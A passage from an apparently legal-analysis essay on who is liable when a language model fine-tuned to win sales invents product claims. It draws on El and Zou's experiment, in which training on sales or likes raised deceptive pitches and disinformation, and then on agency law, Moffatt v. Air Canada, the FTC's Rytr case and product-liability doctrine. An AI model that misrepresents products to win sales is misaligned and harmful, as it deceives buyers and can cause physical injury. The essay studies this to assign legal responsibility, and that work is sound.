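Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. If El and Zou judged one pitch per product, Llama's two rates amount to about 23 flagged pitches before training and 27 after. The margin of error on that gap is about 1.3 percentage points either way, four times the gap. Generating 36,000 pitches from each model is fairly easy. Reviewing them takes more work, because at these rates an automated judge would flag about 1,750 pitches for a person to check.

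Errors by the judge can also change the attributable fraction substantially. If half a percentage point of each Qwen sales rate were false alarms, the true rates would be 0.41% and 0.93%, and the attributable fraction would rise from 36% to 56%. If the judge instead tended to mistake enthusiastic writing for deception, the trained model would look more deceptive than it was. Human reviewers therefore need to check the flagged pitches and a sample of the others.

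The 65% figure is uncertain. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with their second simulated audience, Qwen's social-media disinformation rose from 2.70% to 4.79%, an attributable fraction of only 44%. The trained rate was the same as before, but the base rate was higher, even though the base model had not trained on either audience. The difference is about 11 posts out of 1,024, which could be chance variation in what the base model wrote. Averaging the two base rates gives an attributable fraction of about 54%.

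### "More likely than not"

In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. If the only evidence is the rates of false statements with and without the training, the claimant has to show an attributable fraction above 50%, meaning that the training more than doubled the rate.

Judge Kozinski (1995) applied this arithmetic in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a federal appeals case decided under California law. Two children with limb defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Such defects occurred in about one birth in a thousand even without the drug, so the families had to show a rate above two in a thousand among mothers who took it. None of their statistical experts claimed a rate that high. Kozinski held that a smaller increase "actually tends to disprove legal causation",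 and the court refused to admit the evidence. A buyer who sued the marketing firm with only Llama's ratio of 1.14 as evidence would face the same problem.

Other courts have used the same threshold, but not all. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list on a defence lawyer's blog, includes a 2001 New York federal decision that required a ratio above two and a 2005 federal appeals decision that discussed the threshold without ruling on it. Elsewhere, Tortini criticises an appeals court for relying on a case that accepted ratios below two. A fine-tuner therefore can't assume that every judge will apply the threshold strictly.

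Kozinski admitted that the threshold would produce some unjust results, and El and Zou's figures show how. Training would raise the number of false pitches per million from Llama from 22,800 to about 26,000. No buyer could recover from the marketing firm on these rates alone, even though its training added 3,200 false pitches. By contrast, taking the 65% for Qwen's social-media posts at face value, a claim over any of the 47,900 false posts per million would pass the threshold, although the base model would have produced about 16,600 false posts anyway.

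A regulator can act on the 3,200 without identifying any buyer who saw one. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein as saying that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability of a causal link is very low, while a court needs a probability above 50%. Weinstein was describing rulemaking, and an agency that sues a company still has to prove its case. But the FTC's test for deception doesn't require proof that the training led to a particular sale.

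Small ratios are more believable in a comparison of two models than in medicine. Green and colleagues explain that epidemiologists are wary of weak associations because some other difference between the groups may account for them. People who take a drug, for example, may differ in other ways from people who don't. An expert comparing two models can hold everything constant except the weights. So a ratio of 1.14 from a large enough sample would be good evidence that the training caused extra false claims in general, though it could not show which ones.

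Kozinski gave the most weight to research an expert had done independently of any lawsuit, and after that to work that had passed peer review. El and Zou's experiment was independent, but it used other models and products. A test of the marketing firm's own model will usually happen because of the lawsuit, so its designer should follow a published method closely and explain any departure from it. A second laboratory should repeat the test if possible, since Green and colleagues warn that a single study rarely settles a question of cause and effect.

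### Rerunning the exact prompt

Averages cover pitches for the whole catalogue, not just the one the injured buyer relied on. Green and colleagues quote the epidemiologist's caution that a causal link in a group does not show the cause in any one person. According to the law firm Dechert, a fourth edition of the manual came out on December 31, 2025, and Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* describes much of the epidemiology chapter as carried over from the previous edition.

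The average can also greatly understate the effect of the training. Suppose none of the 23 products that the base Llama model misdescribed were among the 27 that the trained model misdescribed. The training would then have caused all 27 false pitches and removed 23 others, but the attributable fraction would still be 12%. The fraction is a minimum, and the true share of false pitches due to training could be much higher.

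Kozinski wrote that a ratio below two can still support a claim when combined with evidence about the particular claimant. In his example, a study finds a ratio of 1.5 for smoking but doesn't account for drinking. A woman who doesn't drink might show that the ratio is above two among non-drinkers.

This is much easier with a language model, because an expert can rerun the exact prompt. In the injury version, the expert would give both models the battery case's description and the retailer's prompt, perhaps 1,000 times each. Suppose the promise of an automatic cut-off appeared in 4 of the base model's drafts and 60 of the fine-tuned model's. The attributable fraction for that prompt would be 93%, well above the threshold regardless of the catalogue average. If the promise appeared about equally often in both sets of drafts, the test could clear the marketing firm.

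The expert has to decide in advance which wordings count as the same promise. "Built-in overheating protection" is probably close enough to a promise of an automatic cut-off, but "designed with safety in mind" isn't.

Because the models' outputs are sampled randomly, rerunning the base model cannot show what it would have written in place of the one draft the retailer published. The expert can only estimate how likely each model was to make the promise. Setting the temperature to zero makes the output nearly repeatable, but the retailer may never have used that setting.

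Rare false claims are the hardest to trace, and even one that appears once in 10,000 drafts can lead to a fire. If the base model never mentions a cut-off in 1,000 drafts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the fine-tuned model mentions one in only three drafts, the expert has shown very little and needs many more runs.

### When the base model's honesty was fragile

Even if comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model shows that a marketing firm's training introduced the false statements, the firm can reasonably argue that the base model was too easy to make deceptive. The comparison doesn't measure this. If ordinary sales training is enough to make a model invent safety features, and the developer expected customers to train it for sales, some of the fault may lie with the base model even if it was accurate on release.

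Giving the same training to a different base model tests whether a false statement comes from the base model or from the fine-tuning. El and Zou did something close to this when they trained Qwen and Llama on the same news articles with the same simulated audience. Under text feedback, disinformation rose in Qwen's posts and fell in Llama's. Training a model to win likes therefore doesn't always increase disinformation, and Qwen's increase must depend partly on Qwen itself.

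The larger rise in Qwen's disinformation rate helps a fine-tuner who used Qwen, but less than it first appears. After training, Qwen's rate was still lower than Llama's, at 4.79% against 5.53%, so a customer who had switched to Llama, the apparently sturdier model, would have published slightly more disinformation. Qwen's developer could reasonably argue that its model started with a lower rate and so had more room to get worse. To decide whether a different base model would have prevented the harm, a court should compare the two models' rates after training as well as how much each rate changed.

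The contrast between the models also depends on the training method. With the second simulated audience, text feedback again raised Qwen's rate, by 77%, and lowered Llama's slightly. But rejection fine-tuning lowered both rates, Qwen's by 12% and Llama's by 25%. An expert who tested only one method could misjudge which base model was fragile.

The marketing firm's case would allow a cleaner test than El and Zou's, because an expert could train any open-weight model on the firm's fixed set of records of shoppers' choices. El and Zou's two models each learned from their own winning posts, so they never trained on identical text. The comparison models should be of similar size and must have been available to the firm at the time. There should be several, since either side could otherwise pick the one that suits its argument.

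If false claims rise by a similar amount in all the models, the training is the likely cause and the developer has a strong defence. If they rise only in the model the marketing firm used, and that model ends up less accurate than the others, this is evidence of a weakness in the base model. The marketing firm could still be liable, because it chose that model and could have run the first comparison before giving the model to the retailer.

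## Holding the deployer responsible: agency and consumer-protection law

A shopper who sues the retailer doesn't need this testing, because the case doesn't depend on whether the word "silicone" came from the base model, the fine-tuning or the prompt. The retailer's only real defense is that the model, not the retailer, made the statement. Employers have long made the same argument about their salespeople, and it usually fails under agency law.

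### The commissioned salesperson

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules on agency. No legislature enacted these rules, but courts often follow them. Under section 1.01, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

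The closest human parallel to the retailer's model is a shop assistant who works on commission and has clear instructions to be honest. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a hard plastic phone case is silicone, and the customer buys it.

The instructions help the shop on one point, actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. An assistant instructed to be honest can't reasonably believe that the shop wants it to lie, unless a manager has heard its false claim about silicone and praised it.

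The shop is still liable under section 7.07, which makes employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Selling cases is the assistant's assigned work, and the lie helped the shop make a sale. The rule excludes an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer, such as lying to a customer to sell the assistant's own old phone. Wanting the commission doesn't make the lie independent, because the sale benefits the shop too. The shop is liable however carefully it trained its staff.

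Apparent authority leads to the same result. Under section 2.03, it exists when a customer reasonably believes that the assistant may act for the shop and the belief traces to something the shop did, such as putting the assistant behind the counter. According to *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, it can never arise solely from what the supposed agent did, so a stranger who poses as staff can't bind the shop. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a casebook chapter, gives the example of an owner who tells customers that a helper will assist with the sale of a bike. The helper says the bike is made of vibranium, a fictional metal, and the owner is liable for the fraud. The shop is still liable if it privately told the assistant to be honest, because the customer never heard that instruction.

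A shop can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising staff. That claim is much easier to prove if managers noticed that staff were lying to earn commission and left the scheme unchanged.

Training a model on winning pitches resembles paying a salesperson commission, because both reward the sale whether or not the claim was true. El and Zou told their models to be honest, and flagged misrepresentation still rose slightly. Because the marketing firm set the reward, the retailer is more like a shop that hires an assistant who learned to sell on commission at another firm, and that shop is still liable for the assistant's lies.

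### A model is not a legal agent

The parallel with agency law is imperfect because Section 1.01 describes a relationship between two persons who both consent, and a language model is not a person and cannot consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, though some scholars dispute it. The article suggests, as a possible compromise, that the case for applying agency rules grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

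The gap matters because section 7.07 makes an employer liable for a tort that somebody else committed. A shop assistant who knowingly lies to a customer commits fraud, and the shop is liable for it. A model owes no duties and cannot commit a tort, so strictly speaking there is no tort to attribute to the retailer. When a model writes the same sentence, perhaps nobody at any of the three companies knew it was false. A shop could then escape a fraud claim by replacing its assistant with software.

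Unlike a language model, a human shop assistant is personally liable for lying, and the shop can dismiss one who keeps doing it. The assistant also misled one customer at a time, whereas the silicone pitch reached 100,000 buyers. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

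Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, treat an AI program as an agent that has no intentions but creates risks. They propose holding the people and companies behind it to objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone actually knew or wanted. Courts already apply such standards in negligence, where the test is what a reasonable person would have done, and in contract, where a party's words mean what a reasonable listener would take them to mean. Where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the companies that designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. They would also presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

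Their reason is that rules about a speaker's state of mind exist mainly to protect human freedom. If honest mistakes were punishable, people might stop saying true and useful things. A program has no such freedom to protect. One objection is that the retailer does have this freedom and might stop using models if every error were expensive. This objection is weak for product descriptions, because a retailer can check a claim about silicone before making it.

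A more serious problem is that reasonableness can be a lower standard than the one for employers. A shop is liable for a human assistant's lie however careful the shop was, but it might avoid liability for its model's deceptive pitch if it took reasonable care. That would conflict with Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. They would keep strict liability wherever it already applies to humans, so to be consistent, the shop should be liable for its model regardless of care. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, which don't settle the point for sales.

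*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also rejects legal personhood for AI, and offers factors for deciding when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular rule. Neither proposal is settled law, although California already bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Most retailers will gain little from this gap in the law, because a claimant can usually treat the model's sales pitch as the retailer's own statement.

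### Moffatt and negligent misrepresentation

The best-known ruling to take that approach is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had just died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and booked two flights, but the airline refused the refund.

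Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, a basis for liability that does not depend on agency law.

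The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, and recovered the C$650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

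The Air Canada ruling is a Canadian small-claims decision and does not bind American courts. The airline also defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A retailer with good testing records would have a better chance of showing that it took reasonable care, but those records would not help it argue that it isn't responsible for the information on its website.

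The phone-case buyers could prove most of the same elements. The retailer had the product description and could have seen that it did not mention silicone. If the plastic case was worth $14, each buyer lost $6 and all 100,000 together lost $600,000.

American law is less favorable to plaintiffs. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers businesses that carelessly supply false information for others to use in their transactions, but states apply it differently. New York courts require a special relationship between the parties, which an ordinary retail sale rarely creates, and in some states the economic-loss rule blocks the claim.

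The injured buyer has a stronger claim. Under section 402B of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relies on the seller's false public statement about a product's character or quality, even if the seller was not careless. In a state that follows the section, the buyer could seek the full $1 million from the retailer without proving anything about how the model was trained or tested.

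### Is the fine-tuner the retailer's agent?

The marketing firm can be an agent because, unlike the model, it is a legal person. The leading case on whether an AI vendor acts as its customers' agent is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's applicant-screening software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

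Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated intentionally. She allowed the claims that its software disadvantaged protected groups regardless of intent, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to that software. Lin reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She said the supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty would not be an agent.

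In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim against Workday over age discrimination. In June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held an agent under that law directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, so Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

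No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or discriminated against anyone. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the proposed class actions and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so agency has to be judged job by job. Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes from 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This roughly resembles comparing a model with and without its fine-tuning, and it could damage the applicants' case if the two groups of employers are otherwise similar. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

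Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, uses the Restatement to defend Lin's approach. Control is the difficult element, because an employer can't inspect the vendor's decision rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Chang argues that employers keep this right when they can end the contract, reconfigure features, audit results or override decisions. For Chang, the question is who holds the power to decide, so a contract that calls the vendor an independent contractor doesn't settle the matter.

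Chang also draws support from a 2025 California regulation that defines agents in similar terms, and from Mobley's lawyers, who have adopted the theory. The regulation is useful support, at least in employment cases, but the lawyers are arguing for their client, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the theory.

In the phone case, the marketing firm is probably an independent contractor rather than the retailer's agent, because it trained a model and handed it over, and the retailer wrote the prompt and published the pitches. The answer would change if the firm ran the model itself and posted pitches to the shop every day, subject to the retailer's instructions. Pitches that went live seconds after the model wrote them would be good evidence that the retailer had delegated the decision, just as Chang treats rejections within minutes as evidence against Workday.

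Even then the firm would probably not be the retailer's employee, because section 7.07 requires control over the manner and means of the work, such as how the firm trains its models. This matters because, according to a business-law textbook from Lumen Learning, a principal is usually liable for a non-employee agent's misrepresentations but not for physical damage the agent causes. The invented cut-off is both a misrepresentation and a cause of physical damage, so a careful lawyer would rely on apparent authority or on the retailer's own liability for what it published.

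In practice, agency adds little to the phone-case buyers' claims. *Mobley* matters to job applicants because Title VII lets them sue an employer's agent directly. The buyers can already sue the retailer over its own pitch, and the marketing firm is liable for any tort it committed, whether or not it was an agent. Agency matters mainly when the marketing firm speaks to customers through its own accounts.

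Chang concludes that a developer that publishes model weights is not the agent of a business that downloads and uses them, because nobody has delegated anything to it. The same article discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had prompted ChatGPT and recognised within about an hour and a half that its answer was false. Chang argues that the user remained the decision-maker. The retailer was in a similar position, since it had its own prompt and a product description to check the output against, but the shoppers had neither.

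### Deception under federal and state consumer law

Consumer-protection law avoids most of these problems. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require proof of intent, carelessness or an agency relationship, and the silicone pitch already meets it.

The FTC could also call the retailer's conduct unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A $6 loss is small, but the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial. Online shoppers would have trouble avoiding the loss because they can't feel the case before buying it. The retailer could argue that automated descriptions keep prices down, but it would have to explain why it couldn't also check them.

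Section 5 is less useful for getting the buyers' money back. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop rather than a fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of winning refunds directly in federal court. The remaining route is slower and, for most violations, requires proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A retailer that told its model to be truthful has a decent defence on that point.

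State consumer statutes are therefore more useful to the buyers, since many of them allow private claims, though their tests vary. California's false-advertising law covers claims that the seller knew or should have known were untrue, so the retailer could argue that it was careful. New York's statute on deceptive practices allows a buyer to recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, so a buyer who lost $6 could claim $50. New York's state courts do not allow class actions for that minimum sum, but federal courts can allow them.

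Enforcement against AI sales agents is still largely untested. When the FTC set aside its order against the writing service Rytr, it promised to keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law, which describes the retailer. But Nair counted the agency's AI cases up to August 2026 and found none about what an AI agent had done.

### When the supplier of a tool is liable

Section 5 can also apply to a company that never communicates with shoppers. Under the means and instrumentalities theory, a business violates the section if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The theory most obviously applies to the marketing firm, and the Rytr case shows how far the current FTC would take it.

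Rytr's service included a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific, often material details that were unrelated to the user's input and would almost certainly be false when the user published them. The silicone claim is a similar invention. That December, the commissioners voted 3–2 to approve a settlement banning Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. A year later, under a new administration, the two sitting commissioners both voted to cancel the settlement.

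The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which the theory may apply, and finds that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them:

1. A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created any. A marketing firm that wrote the silicone pitch and sent it to the retailer would fit, but one that delivered only a model would have a good defence.
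2. The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's service had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. A sales model has honest uses too, and most of its pitches may be accurate.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate section 5. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them or that Rytr had reason to know of any deception.

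The best argument against the marketing firm is what it knew. Rytr could say that it didn't know what happened to its reviews, but the marketing firm trained its model specifically to write pitches for publication. The FTC would still have to show that the firm had reason to expect false pitches. It would have strong evidence if the firm's own tests found an invented safety feature in 60 of 1,000 drafts and the firm delivered the model without a warning. A firm that ran no tests would have a better defense, but "reason to know" does not require actual knowledge, and published research had already described the risk.

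The firm would reply that knowing in general that models sometimes invent things is not enough. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson made a similar point in his original dissent, arguing that the theory against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and billboards. The comparison isn't very convincing for software that writes, because Rytr, unlike a pencil, allegedly supplied false details that its customers had never asked for.

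A developer that released open weights faces little risk under this theory, since it may not know that the retailer exists. A developer that hosted the fine-tuning would know more, particularly if it could see that the training data rewarded only sales. But wanting to sell is not evidence of intent to deceive, and the FTC would need something closer to the marketing firm's test results.

Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so no court reviewed the FTC's reasoning, and a future commission could return to the earlier view. The rule on knowledge is more likely to last because it rests on court decisions, including a 1963 federal appeals ruling against the Waltham Watch Company. A marketing firm that finds in testing that its model makes false claims should therefore fix the model or warn the retailer before delivery.

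## Suing the fine-tuner and the developer under American tort law

The buyer injured by the battery case may have a claim for the full $1 million against the retailer, but a small online shop may not have the money, and the marketing firm and the developer might. Neither sold the buyer anything, so the buyer needs a tort claim against each, in product liability or negligence.

In product liability, the buyer must show that the model was a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. The timing of the defect matters most to the developer, because the marketing firm trained the model after the developer released the weights.

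### Whether a model is a product

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the field, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count when their distribution and use are similar to those of tangible property. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not. Ramakrishnan (2026) cites both rulings in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and regards the question as unsettled.

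The first major ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from a federal district court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". For example, the lack of age checks could count as a product defect, but the characters' remarks about suicide could not.

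The distinction between ideas and products creates a difficulty for a buyer who was hurt by relying on a false sentence. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the book's contents as ideas rather than as a product. However, it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because they are technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as one.

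The buyer should therefore focus on how the marketing firm built the model. The firm trained it to win sales without rewarding accuracy, and added no step to check its claims against the product description. Conway accepted similar reasoning when she found that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But a plaintiff can trace almost any harmful output to some design choice, so a court that took this reasoning far enough would leave little of the exclusion for ideas and expressions.

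The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Even if a court accepted that it was, the argument would help a marketing firm less, because the Constitution does not protect false advertising for a product.

*Garcia* never reached a trial or an appeal. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and several similar suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The ruling is useful to later plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts, and the court made it on the assumption that everything Garcia alleged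 was true.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but coordinating the suits did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

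In a Florida federal case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The marketing firm would find it harder to argue this, because it knew what its model was for.

A plaintiff can also win on negligence without settling whether the model is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* discusses that verdict and urges California courts to extend product liability to such features, which they had not yet done. An injured buyer should plead both negligence and product liability.

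### A defect in design or in warnings

A single false safety promise among thousands of accurate pitches is probably not a manufacturing defect, though it resembles the one bottle in a batch that explodes. The bottle is defective because it departs from its maker's plan, whereas the marketing firm's model has exactly the weights that the firm's training produced. Ramakrishnan also thinks the label probably doesn't suit flaws of this kind.

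A design claim against the marketing firm is fairly strong. The buyer's case improves if a safer alternative existed, such as the penalty for unacceptable tactics that Wei and colleagues added to their training. A filter that blocks any safety claim missing from the product description would be simpler.

California's standard jury instruction also helps the buyer. Once the buyer proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The marketing firm would have to persuade a jury that the extra phone case sales outweighed the risk that the model would invent safety features.

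A design claim against the developer is harder to frame. Ramakrishnan points out that the main stage of training a base model is an automated search, so nobody designs its weights in the ordinary sense. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" may confuse them. This objection is weaker against the marketing firm, because it chose the reward.

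In a warning claim, the buyer argues that the supplier should have told someone about the danger. The marketing firm could have told the retailer that training on sales can produce invented claims and that a person should check every safety feature before publication. The buyer would need to show that the retailer would have followed the advice. Many courts make this easier by presuming that people heed adequate warnings.

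If the marketing firm built the model for only one retailer, the buyer's product-liability claim could still fail under Sharkey's distinction between mass-market and custom models, leaving only a negligence claim.

### When fine-tuning changes the product

The developer's best defence is substantial modification, which in American product law means that someone else later changed a safe product and made it dangerous. The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). An employer bought a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate and cut a hole in the gate to suit its method of making beads on a cord. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old worker, put his hand through the hole and the machine crushed it.

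New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable under product liability or negligence, because the machine was reasonably safe when sold and the employer's alteration caused the injury. The court added that a manufacturer is not responsible for an employer's deliberate choice to bypass a safety feature, even if that choice was foreseeable.

The developer would argue that the marketing firm created the defect by modifying the model. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompt could support this argument, if the promise of a cut-off was rare before the firm's training and common after it.

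The comparison with *Robinson* is imperfect because the marketing firm made the model less truthful only as a side effect of seeking more sales. The buyer's better argument is that the developer released the model for others to modify. New York courts make an exception for products whose makers purposely allow them to be used without a safety feature. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court refused to dismiss a claim merely because someone had taken the removable overhead guard off a forklift. A developer that publishes weights and invites businesses to fine-tune them looks more like the forklift maker than like Reed-Prentice.

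The developer may have had a duty to warn even if the modification defence defeats a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder, and 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand in it. Hobart had learned that many customers were removing the guards and had begun putting warnings on newer grinders, but the store's older grinder had none.

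New York's highest court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration, even if *Robinson* protects it from a design claim. The court reasoned that a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof machine. The case then returned to the federal appeals court, which upheld a verdict for Liriano. The jury had assigned Hobart only 5% of the responsibility it shared with the store.

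*Liriano* fits open-weight models well. A developer cannot make open weights impossible to retrain, but it can easily warn in the model's documentation that optimizing the model for sales may increase false claims. A developer that encouraged commercial fine-tuning after El and Zou's experiment would have trouble arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

The developer can also use the same research in its defense. Courts often excuse a supplier from warning professional buyers about dangers already known in their trade. As the problem becomes better known, the developer can more easily argue that a specialist marketing firm needed no warning. Both this argument and the claim that the developer should have foreseen the danger are weaker for models fine-tuned before the research appeared.

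States also differ on the modification defence. In many, an alteration protects the manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. Misuse works similarly, and the Ohio appeals decision in *Welch Sand and Gravel v. O & K Trojan* (1995) is an authority on foreseeable misuse. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model to write sales copy is hardly misuse unless the developer's licence forbids it. Even a prohibition would offer limited protection if the developer knew customers routinely ignored it.

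The retailer's later failure to check the pitch is unlikely to break the chain of causation between the marketing firm and the fire. A later act usually breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable, and the firm trained the model to write pitches for shops to publish.

A developer may learn of the danger only after release. Sharkey notes that the 1998 Restatement recognises a duty to warn after sale when a seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm. This duty also depends on whether the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning. A company that hosts fine-tuning can email its customers. An open-weight developer may not know who downloaded the model, but it can post a warning on the download page.

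Sharkey goes further, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where the US Supreme Court held that makers of equipment for Navy ships could have a duty to warn sailors about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, Sharkey suggests that a developer might have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that customers are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material.

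The analogy is weaker for the battery case. *DeVries* is a maritime decision, and its duty arises only when the original product requires the dangerous part. The ships' equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but a language model can write product descriptions without any training on sales. The buyer would do better to rely on *Liriano*.

### The base model as a component

The developer can also defend itself as a component supplier. Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement makes such a supplier liable for physical harm in two situations:

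1. The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

In the first situation, the buyer has to show that the base model was defective before the marketing firm fine-tuned it. If the base model already made up safety features when given an ordinary sales prompt, the buyer has a good argument. The case is harder if the base model was accurate but unusually easy to corrupt, although a comparable model that stayed truthful after the same training would show that a safer design was available. A small difference in truthfulness between the two models would probably not be enough.

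The second situation depends on how much the developer helped to build the sales model. Google's dispute with Garcia is the best available guide. Character.AI's founders had worked on Google's LaMDA language model before leaving to start their company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and had supplied cloud services and specialised chips without which the app could not have existed.

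The district court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Google strongly disagreed, telling Law360 that it had not created or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The case settled before anyone had to prove what Google contributed.

How the rule applies to fine-tuning depends on the arrangement. A developer that only releases open weights has probably not participated in the integration, because it may never hear of the marketing firm. The *Garcia* ruling also gives open developers some support, since Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But that reasoning protects a company whose published ideas others copy, and a developer whose actual weights run inside the sales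 model has supplied something much more like a component.

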